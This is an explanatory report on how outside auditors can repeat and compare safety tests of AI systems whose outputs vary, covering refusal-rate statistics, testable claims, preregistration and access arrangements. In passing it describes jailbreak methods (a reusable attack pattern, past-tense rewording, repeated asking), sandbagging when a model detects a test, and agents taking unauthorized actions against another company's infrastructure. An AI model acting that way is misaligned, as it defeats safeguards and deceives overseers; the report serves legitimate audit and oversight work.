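# Reproducibility standards for third-party audits of AI systems whose outputs vary

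## Why one safety test can give different results, and what it means to repeat it

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a person or organization outside the company that built it checks the company's claims about the system's safety. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which someone gives the system questions or tasks and scores its responses. Reproducibility standards are the rules for repeating these tests and comparing the new results with the old ones. They are hard to write for AI systems because the same system can respond differently each time it gets the same input.

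In the simplest case, a tester asks a language model for something harmful, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, ten times in the same words. The model refuses nine times and supplies the instructions once. What may the developer claim from this result, and what may an outside auditor conclude?

If a model refuses a harmful request in nine of ten attempts, the developer may report that count and the settings used, but not claim simply that the model refuses the request. An auditor who sends the request once will probably see a refusal, which confirms very little, and one who sends it ten more times may well get a different count. If the model's true rate of answering is one in ten and the attempts are independent, a second set of ten will contain no harmful answer about 35% of the time, exactly one about 39% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. A developer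 who counted one harmful answer and an auditor who counted three can therefore both have run the test properly. Ten attempts also do not establish that the true rate is one in ten, because the usual 95% interval for one answer in ten runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

### How the variation arises, and the words for the parts of a test

A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. At every step, it computes a probability for each possible next piece, given the text so far. The software then draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. Suppose, to simplify, that a reply can open only with "Sorry", at 90% probability, or "Sure", at 10%, and that the opening determines the rest. The model will then refuse about nine times in ten, and the reply a particular user gets depends on the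 draw.

The temperature setting spreads or concentrates the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, then rescales them to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities in the example stay at 90% and 10%. At 0.5, the probability of "Sorry" rises to about 98.8%, and at 2 it falls to 75%. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software always takes the most probable piece instead, and this model would refuse every time. A developer who tested only at zero could truthfully report no harmful answers while users at a temperature of 1 were getting harmful answers one time in ten. The draws come from a random number generator, whose starting number, called the seed, fixes their sequence.

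An evaluation is a defined set of tests with rules for scoring the results. Each question, request or task in it is an item, and each attempt by the model at an item is a trial, so the example has one item and ten trials. A run is one pass through an evaluation under one set of settings. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory, retry rules and control code through which the model attempts a task. It can change a result even when the model stays the same. For example, a harness that allowed up to ten attempts and kept the first reply that was not a refusal would record this item as answered about 65% of the time. When there are thousands of replies, refusals are often identified by a judge model, a second language model that reads and labels each reply.

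Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran a larger experiment similar to the ten-request one. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests (items) to four openly available models, repeating each request at four temperatures with five seeds. This gave 20 trials per item for each model, or 70,080 replies in total. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests. When the temperature was fixed at 1 and only the seed varied, the share was 13 to 24%. It was still 5 to 12% at temperature zero, which Larsen attributes to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge model.

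Some of this instability is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of unstable requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied widely by topic, with most requests for copyrighted text unstable but very few of those about self-harm. The share also depended on which model judged the replies. For the same replies from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% with one judge model and 27% with another. All four tested models were small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the largest systems.

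These qualifications do not remove the practical worry, because a person who wants the harmful answer can ask again. Among the requests that obtained full compliance at least once, Larsen put the median expected number of attempts before the first success at two. Testing each request only once would have missed much of this compliance.

### What each party needs from a repeated test

Three parties have an interest in the second result. The developer makes the safety claim, a statement that a named system stays within a stated limit of harmful capability or behaviour. Suppose the claim is that the system gives a prohibited answer to fewer than 1.5% of harmful requests of a named kind. The ten trials above do not refute it. If the model answered that one request a tenth of the time and always refused the other 99 of its kind, the overall rate would be 0.1%. The developer therefore needs a repeated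 test that tests the claim as stated, and some assurance that nobody will read a chance difference as a contradiction. It may also learn something from the result. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it invites outside testers to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. Its arrangements include independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts.

A third-party auditor needs repeated trials and good records to distinguish chance from error, and error from misstatement, but both can be scarce. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers were getting days with a model where they had once had weeks, and researchers often shared a single connection with a cap on its use. Under a cap, each extra trial on one item leaves fewer for the others. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation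 METR, told Axios that companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". This gives auditors a reason to attribute an awkward discrepancy to noise. It is one argument for having the parties fix a decision rule in advance that specifies which results count as supporting the claim, given the uncertainty in those results.

A regulator may never query the model itself and may have to act on two reports by other people that do not quite match, so it needs results that do not depend on who obtained them. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that weak standards for repeating AI research leave policymakers unable to separate genuine findings from noise, and that companies can then exploit their better information. Their argument concerns research papers, but it applies at least as strongly to safety claims, because the developer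 holds the model, the logs and usually the test.

### Three things that people call reproducing a result

Replay means running the same computation again to obtain the identical output. In the example, the auditor would load the same model with the same settings and the same ten seeds. If all ten replies matched the developer's record word for word, the auditor would have strong evidence that the record was authentic, which could end a dispute over whether the harmful answer ever occurred. The replay would add no information about how often the model gives harmful answers, because the same seeds produce the same draws.

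Replay can also fail when the original results were reported accurately, so a failed replay is poor evidence of misreporting. When Larsen ran the same requests five times at temperature zero, one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, returned identical text every time for only 17.6% of them.

In a re-analysis, the auditor recomputes the reported result from the stored outputs, without running the model again. In this example, the auditor reads the ten replies, applies the scoring rules and checks that exactly one counts as harmful. If one of the nine replies scored as refusals opens with an apology and then gives half the recipe, the count may rise to two. With complete logs, the auditor could also discover that the developer ran twelve trials and reported ten.

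Errors of this kind can have large consequences. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a 2010 economics paper which reported that growth falls sharply once a country's external debt passes 60% of its output. Governments used the paper to support austerity. Researchers later found missing data and calculation mistakes, and when the data were analysed correctly they saw no common trend across countries. But re-analysis starts from the stored outputs, so it cannot show that they came from the model named in the claim, or that another ten outputs would look similar.

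In a fresh test, the auditor sends the request another ten times, or preferably several hundred, and checks whether the new result agrees with the old one within a stated margin. The individual replies will differ, but the rate of harmful answers should agree. This is the only one of the three procedures that gives direct evidence of how the model will behave next time. It is also the one that most needs a margin set beforehand, because without one either side can call the same pair of numbers a confirmation or a refutation. Harmful-answer rates of 10% and 30% are no real evidence of a difference if each test collected ten replies, but overwhelming evidence if each collected a thousand.

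Gundersen's *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity* draws a similar distinction. It calls a study "outcome reproducible" if a repetition gives the identical output, "analysis reproducible" if the output differs but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and "inferentially reproducible" if a different analysis also leads to that conclusion. Replay aims at the identical output, while a fresh test normally aims at the same conclusion from different output. Gundersen ranks identical output lowest as support for a general conclusion, because getting it from the same code and data on another computer shows only that the result holds on more than one computer. An identical output therefore gives an auditor the weakest support for the safety claim, though it is useful for checking the record.

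### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the study of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Both are forms of precision, meaning how closely repeated measurements agree, usually given as a number such as a standard deviation. The international vocabulary of JCGM (2012), the joint committee that maintains the field's guides, defines repeatability as precision over a short time with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. It defines reproducibility as precision across different locations, operators and measuring systems.

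Repeatability is the agreement between counts when the developer's team sends the request ten times in the morning and ten times after lunch through the same harness. If an auditor sends it from another office, through a separately built harness and with a different judge model, the agreement between the auditor's count and the developer's is called reproducibility. The counts should vary more in the auditor's case because more conditions differ. A developer who knows only how much its own results vary will therefore tend to underestimate how far an honest auditor's results may be from them. Between these two cases, JCGM uses the term "intermediate precision" for measurements made with the same procedure at the same place over a longer period, such as the developer's own rerun some months later.

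Under the definition in JCGM's vocabulary, measurement does not apply to properties without a magnitude, such as "refused" or "answered." A count of refusals is a quantity, so in the metrologists' sense the refusal rate can be reproducible. Two replies with different wording, or even opposite labels, are not by themselves a failure of reproducibility. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), which applies repeatability and reproducibility to language research, stresses that both terms have meaning only for stated conditions. Calling a result reproducible therefore tells the reader nothing definite unless the report lists what changed and what stayed the same.

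Computer scientists have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different and at times opposite ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have obtained again, based its terms on a document by metrologists. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) points out that this document didn't define "replicability", so ACM went beyond its source in pairing the two terms. In 2020 ACM swapped the two definitions to match usage in other sciences. According to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "reproduced" now means that a different team obtained the result with the original team's materials, and "replicated" means that a different team obtained it with its own materials. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, writing about AI governance in 2025, deliberately keep the older definitions, in which "reproducibility" involves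 a different team and a different set-up.

An auditor's report that says only "we reproduced the developer's result" could mean that the auditor reran the developer's code or built a new test from scratch. Metrologists define reproducibility as agreement, within a stated margin, between results from different teams or equipment testing the same thing. This definition is the more useful one for safety audits because it allows for outputs that vary and requires the parties to state the margin.

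### Auditors before standards

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Audit methods are less developed than the hiring of auditors. In an earlier discussion of third-party testing, UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, said the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. The field has grown a good deal since, but in September 2026 Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Until there is one, each auditor and developer will have to agree on how many trials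 make up a test and how far two results may differ before someone has to explain the difference.

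## Stating the safety claim so that it can be tested

An auditor can confirm or contradict a developer's result only by testing the same claim, and developers often word their claims too loosely for that. In the summary of a July 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 "maintained high harmless response rates" on harmful requests. Read on its own, that sentence can't be refuted by any result because it gives no minimum for a "high" rate, and "the model reliably refuses" has the same defect.

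### The parts of a testable claim

The running example, a prohibited answer to fewer than 1.5% of harmful requests of a named kind, at least contains a number. An auditor who tried to test it would still have to make choices that the developer could dispute afterwards. A fuller version might read:

> Version 3 of the model gives a prohibited answer in fewer than 1.5% of single attempts, averaged over all English-language requests for instructions for making a chemical on a published list. This rate applies when the model runs in the public chat product with the product's usual instructions, filters and temperature. An answer is prohibited if it contains at least one step from a fixed list of enabling steps. A test on newly drawn requests supports the claim if the upper 95% confidence bound for the rate of prohibited answers is below 1.5%.

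The wording starts with the system because a model's name alone does not identify the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt, the text placed before the user's message, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A refusal rate for "the model" could therefore refer to several different systems.

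The definition of a failure matters as much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on how testers provoke the behaviour, sample replies and score them, as well as on the model. A judge that flags borderline replies will produce a higher rate for the same model than one that doesn't.

The percentage in the claim also needs a stated denominator, such as the number of prompts or the number of responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published figure for an older model, Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported four cases where the model produced something more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted by prompt, that is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If only those four prompts drew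 harmful responses, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24% (one per prompt) to 1.2% (all five per prompt).

The same figure shows why a threshold needs a decision rule. The observed 1.2% is below 1.5%, but Kaur's 95% interval for the rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rule in the wording above would leave the claim unsupported. A more lenient rule, which rejects the claim only if the whole interval lies above 1.5%, would let the developer pass. It would also make it easier to pass with a small test, because a small test gives a wide interval. The burden of proof should be on the developer, and the rule should allow three outcomes: the claim is supported if the interval lies below the threshold, contradicted if it lies above, and otherwise undecided until someone collects more data.

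The required level of confidence is a policy choice, and Kaur derives it from the losses that errors cause. Let *L* be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The test result must multiply those odds by 1/(*LO*) or less. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, needs evidence that cuts the odds a hundredfold.

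Some limits on the harm rate are too low for this kind of test. Kaur calculates how well at most 100,000 independent trials can distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. If the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a result with no harmful outputs cannot halve the odds that the model has the higher rate rather than the lower one. A limit of 1.5% is comfortably testable, but a limit of one in a million would need support from some other kind of evidence.

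### Failure on these requests, or on requests like them

The phrase "newly drawn requests" in the claim specifies what a score should estimate, which many evaluation reports leave unclear. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance over all potential similar items.

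Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the system fails on item *i*. The benchmark failure rate is the average of *p*ᵢ over the *n* items in the test. The generalized failure rate is the average over the whole population the items came from. Suppose a test has 500 requests, and the system always fails on six of them and never fails on the other 494. Its benchmark failure rate is exactly 1.2%, and every rerun will give the same result. But if the 500 requests are a random sample of a wider population, the upper 95% bound for the population's rate is about 2.4%. The data therefore establish a claim of "below 1.5%" for the benchmark but not for the population.

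More attempts at each item would not close this gap. They reduce the uncertainty from the system's variable output, but not the uncertainty from having picked these 500 requests rather than another 500. For this reason, NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. It notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in the wider population. An auditor who reuses the developer's items should therefore expect closer agreement than one who writes new items. If the claim doesn't specify which rate it means, neither party can tell how much disagreement is normal.

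A safety claim will usually need the generalized rate, because people who want prohibited answers will make requests that are not in the benchmark. But the calculation assumes that the test items resemble a random sample of the population, and often they do not. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 when compared with each other and 0.057 when compared with the real queries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real queries came from ordinary use, and attack prompts should differ from those. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used for the comparison. Until one exists, the developer should at least describe how it sampled its requests, so that an auditor can sample more in the same way.

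### Average rate, worst category and repeated attempts

Two systems can have the same average failure rate and pose different risks. In the table, System A is the one just described, which always answers six of 500 requests. System B has a 1.2% chance of answering any given request, independently on each attempt.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate of prohibited answers per attempt | 1.2% | 1.2% |
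| Rate in the worst of ten equal categories | 12%, if one category holds all six | 1.2% |
| Requests with at least one prohibited answer in ten attempts | 1.2% | 11.4% |
| Requests with a prohibited answer in all ten attempts | 1.2% | practically none |

Both systems meet a 1.5% limit on the mean, but System A may fail badly on one subject, and System B will fail for a fair number of people who simply repeat a request.

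For an item with failure probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of failure in all *k* is *p*ᵏ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the usual names for such measures, pass@*k* for at least one success and pass^*k* for success every time, and treats them as optimistic and pessimistic views of a model's capability. "Success" there means completing a task. In a safety claim, the cautious measure is pass@*k* if success means obtaining a prohibited answer, and pass^*k* if it means refusing. System B, for example, refuses all ten times for only 88.6% of requests. "Reliably refuses" most naturally means refusing every time, but the figure behind such a claim may well be a mean.

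The choice of measure can change which system looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for several models that each attempted 507 office tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate and second by the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts.

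These measures have limits. The standard estimate of at-least-one from *N* recorded trials, of which *c* succeeded, is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain a success. This is 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*), where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *N*. With one prohibited answer in 20 trials and *k* = 10, the estimate is 50%. The method cannot handle a *k* larger than *N*, so a developer with five trials per request cannot use it to support a claim about ten attempts. With no prohibited answers, the estimate is zero for every *k*. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses that this does not mean the true probability is zero. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, adds that the all-*k* figure predicts new attempts only if they are independent and the configuration stays fixed. A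 person who rewords the request after each refusal breaks the independence assumption, probably to the developer's disadvantage.

Averages also treat all failures as equally bad. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that a system with rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent harmless ones. They recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the mean. To support a claim about the worst category, auditors should name the categories in advance and test enough requests in each, since the worst of ten small samples will look bad partly by chance.

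### Capability, safeguards and comparison

The kind of claim also determines how the auditor should set up the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts claims into three kinds (capability, safeguard robustness and comparison) and recommends a different test harness for each.

To test a claim about what a system can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup, with the tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. A weak setup can hide an ability. When UK AISI tested hacking skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the top budget, so the score is only a lower bound on capability. This matters most when the developer claims that the system cannot do something dangerous, because a weak setup then produces the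 result the developer wants.

A comparison between systems needs fixed tasks, scoring and budget, and either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen beforehand. OpenAI gives the example of METR, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup.

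Testing a claim that safeguards hold requires the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary the claim covers. UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all the malicious cyber requests they tried. They then built a custom harness that reapplied the pattern at every turn. The running example is also a safeguard claim, but as worded it covers only plain requests in English. A test with plain requests can support that claim but not the larger claim that the system withstands experts. To make the larger claim, the developer would have to specify the attackers' skill and budget and count trials differently. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the reply to the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

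OpenAI's playbook leaves open how to test claims about misalignment or a model's general tendencies. The main intergovernmental guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), has a larger gap because it excludes refusal testing from its scope. A network of nine countries and the European Union wrote it for third-party evaluators. An auditor can use the guidance's general steps but will not find a procedure in it for testing the running claim.

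### Committing to the claim before the test

A precise claim still gives little protection if the developer can run the test several times and publish the best result. Suppose the test uses 200 newly drawn requests, with one attempt at each, and the claim is supported only if there are no prohibited answers. A pass then puts the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of prohibited answers just under 1.5%. A system whose true rate is exactly 1.5% passes about 4.9% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times, with new requests each time, the chance of at least one pass is 22%, and with twenty runs it is 63%.

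Preregistration means committing, in public or with a trusted third party, to the hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting the data. If an auditor registers a plan for one run of 200 requests and then does twenty runs, the other nineteen are visible departures from the plan. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams value preregistration because it lets reviewers tell a prediction from an explanation that someone made up after seeing the results.

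*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) observes that the temptation to pick favourable results is greater with AI than with human subjects, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

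Vaccaro's template therefore has entries for the exact model version, the exact prompts, the sampling settings, the retry limit, the judge model and its instructions, the decision rule, and how the tester will handle malformed, refused or filtered replies. This last entry can decide the outcome of a safety test. If a filter cuts off a reply after two steps of a recipe, the tester could count the trial as a failure, count it as a refusal or drop it, and should choose before seeing the totals.

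Registering a claim does not prevent a developer from hiding earlier private test runs. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but this depends on their honesty. An auditor can do better by drawing new requests after the developer has registered the claim. A lucky earlier pass then gives no advantage, and a system at exactly 1.5% again has a 4.9% chance of passing.

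Other proposals allow more flexibility. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, let evaluators change a registered plan if they document and justify the change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion, and gives full credit only if they also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand. Preregistration seems to be rare in practice. According to *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding application by someone building a registration tool, a survey of 635 benchmarks found the preregistration field filled in for 0.0% of them. The applicant has an interest in reporting a low figure, but nothing in the system cards quoted above suggests that it is far off.

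### Whether developers make claims that anyone can check

All this assumes that there is a safety claim to make precise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify. Cotra, who has worked on investigations at METR, is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, and argues that no settled method exists for measuring it. Good scores on alignment benchmarks, in Cotra's view, may only show that training taught the models to do well on them. Cotra considers it too early to talk of verification and thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence. On this view, outside investigators should form hypotheses, look for ways to test them, and publish enough for readers to reach their own judgement.

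The best reply to Cotra draws on Kaur, who wrote two months earlier. Safety tests are informative about some claims and not others, and one can calculate which before running them. If a developer's claim is vague, an auditor, customer or regulator can write a precise version and ask the developer to accept or reject it. There is no scientific obstacle to doing this for countable failures, such as prohibited answers.

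Cotra is right about current practice, as Kaur's own evidence shows. In nine public disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outputs and trials. Cotra is probably also right about loss of control, where the feared event may be too rare to count and a model may behave differently under test. The reply works for claims like the running example, but well-formed claims about refusals are no substitute for the questions about control that nobody yet knows how to put in that form.

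### When a repeatable number measures the wrong thing

Agreement between testers does not establish construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose ten laboratories test the running claim and all find a rate close to 0.8%. Their results are highly reproducible, but if all ten used a judge that marks any reply beginning with an apology as a refusal, they all missed the replies that apologise and then give the recipe. Preregistration does not establish construct validity either, as *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* acknowledges.

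Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to check whether what a test covered matches the claim being made. It distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which cannot. The rate of prohibited answers to a listed set of requests is close to a criterion, but "safe" is a construct, so inferring safety from that rate needs a separate argument. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation to show how much a test of outputs may miss. A model's output can show whether a statement is false, but finding out whether people believe it requires a study of people, and finding out whether it spreads requires a study of the wider system.

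Automatic scoring makes the problem worse because it encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score. NAAIMES advises them to define the concept before choosing the test, measure its components separately, and say what they have left out. For the running claim, the omissions would include other languages, conversations over several messages, and deliberate attacks. Rewording matters too, since published attacks have got past refusals just by putting the request in the past tense. An auditor could resend the same 200 requests in the past tense and report that rate separately. If that rate were 20%, the original 0.8% would still be accurate, but only for the original wording.

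## Securing access, records and the right to publish

Even with a precise claim to test, an auditor depends on the developer, which holds the model and the logs and can limit what the auditor publishes. A developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give the institute its new models. Without access, UK AISI could not repeat earlier tests on those models before their release.

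### Terms to agree before testing

An auditor should therefore settle the main terms in writing before testing starts. Each makes a particular check possible.

| Term | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A frozen copy of the tested version, kept until an agreed date | Replays and fresh tests of the same system months later |
| Control over temperature, seed, system prompt and filters | Testing the system as the claim describes it, and with safeguards removed |
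| Complete outputs, including reasoning traces | Re-analysis of the scores, and a search for signs that the model recognized the test |
| The developer's own logs, including abandoned runs | Re-analysis of the developer's figure, and detection of selective reporting |
| A stated allowance of queries and time | Enough trials to reach a verdict |
| The right to publish adverse results | Comparison of failed audits with successful ones |

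The frozen copy must cover the whole system named in the claim, including its system prompt and filters. Suppose a developer reports a rate of 0.8%, an auditor finds 3% a month later, and the developer replies that it has since changed a filter. If nobody kept the earlier version, neither can tell whether the filter, chance or a mistake explains the gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges that repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. It also says that outside assessors more commonly repeat selected results than whole test suites, choosing those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That saves money, but the contract should let the auditor choose which results to repeat.

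Control over settings lets the auditor match the conditions in the claim and then vary them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given some outside testers versions with fewer safeguards, and "helpful-only" models, which it trains to answer any request. These models would help test the running claim about prohibited answers. If even the helpful-only model rarely produces a correct step towards making a listed chemical, the low rate of prohibited answers is partly due to a lack of knowledge. The low rate is then weak evidence that the same safeguards would work in a more knowledgeable successor.

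Reasoning traces are the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. OpenAI has let several organizations read them to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse because it detects a test. OpenAI also offers "zero-data retention" where a test needs it, which means keeping no copy of the tester's prompts or the model's replies. This keeps the auditor's newly drawn prompts out of the model's training. But the auditor's file is then the only record of the replies, so a developer who doubts it has nothing to compare it with. The parties could solve this by depositing a sealed copy with someone they both trust.

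The developer's logs matter most when a fresh test is impossible or too expensive. In August 2026 METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorized actions against the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rerunning the agents could not have shown what happened in the original incident. The investigators had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' runs and spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

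OpenAI also relied on a review of records for gpt-oss, its openly downloadable models. To estimate what a malicious user could achieve, it retrained the models to be as dangerous as possible. It then sent records of the tests to outside assessors, because few others had the equipment to repeat the work. The assessors' comments led OpenAI to change the retraining. Such a review can find faults, but only in what the developer hands over, so the contract should require a list of all runs, including failed ones.

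Allowing too few requests can prevent an auditor from reaching a verdict. In the 200-request test described earlier, which allows no prohibited answers, a system with a true rate of 0.8%, well below the 1.5% limit, would fail about 80% of the time. An auditor limited to 200 requests would usually have to leave this true claim undecided.

A favourable report is weaker evidence if the developer can stop auditors from publishing unfavourable ones. A developer who commissioned twenty audits and suppressed the failures would gain the same unfair advantage as one who ran the test twenty times itself and published only the best result.

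### Who gives access to whom

The main arrangements differ in who gets access and how much the public knows about the terms. None comes with a published promise to keep old versions of the AI system for reruns.

| Arrangement | Who gets access, and to what | Reruns |
|---|---|---|
| US government agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | A government testing centre: major new models, before and after release | Possible while access lasts |
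| US government agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | The same centre, under a new name: new models before release | No terms reported |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Federal government: models that developers volunteer, for up to 30 days before release | Unknown, because the framework is secret |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, 2025 | Each company: the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed | A single exercise |
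| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six METR employees: internal tools, with access like an employee's | No terms reported, but easier for a team on site |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An auditor hired by each company: whatever the two agree | No terms reported |
| Planned standards body | A body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic: advanced models before deployment | Not yet known |

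The May 2026 agreements of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, provide for evaluations before release and for what it calls targeted research. According to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release*, officials said that these agreements built on ones from Joe Biden's presidency, which had since been renegotiated. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that provided for access both before and after release. Access after release makes it possible to rerun an evaluation later, but the rerun tests a different system if the developer has updated the product in the meantime.

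President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework that gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before release (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). The order also directs officials to develop classified benchmarks of cyber capability, which will help decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

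The public cannot read the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. In September a coalition of policy advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Classified tests have an advantage, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. But outside auditors cannot repeat these tests, so everyone else has to trust the government's testers. One reason for caution is that, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

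In 2025, without government involvement, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. But each company used its own tests, so neither was trying to reproduce a figure the other had reported. The Frontier Model Forum would call this a robustness assessment, which applies different methods to the same safety question. A confirmatory assessment checks the developer's own work, and an auditor of the running claim would want both kinds.

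METR has deeper access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and question employees, but that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

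A team on site can ask for another run when a result looks odd, which is harder for a tester with a few days of remote access. But the team can repeat a test on a replaced version only if Anthropic has kept that version. EconoTimes quoted Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is much less specific. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports. An auditor could assess the controls without counting prohibited answers.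 Mascellino mentions no terms for access, reruns or publication in the two-page text. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

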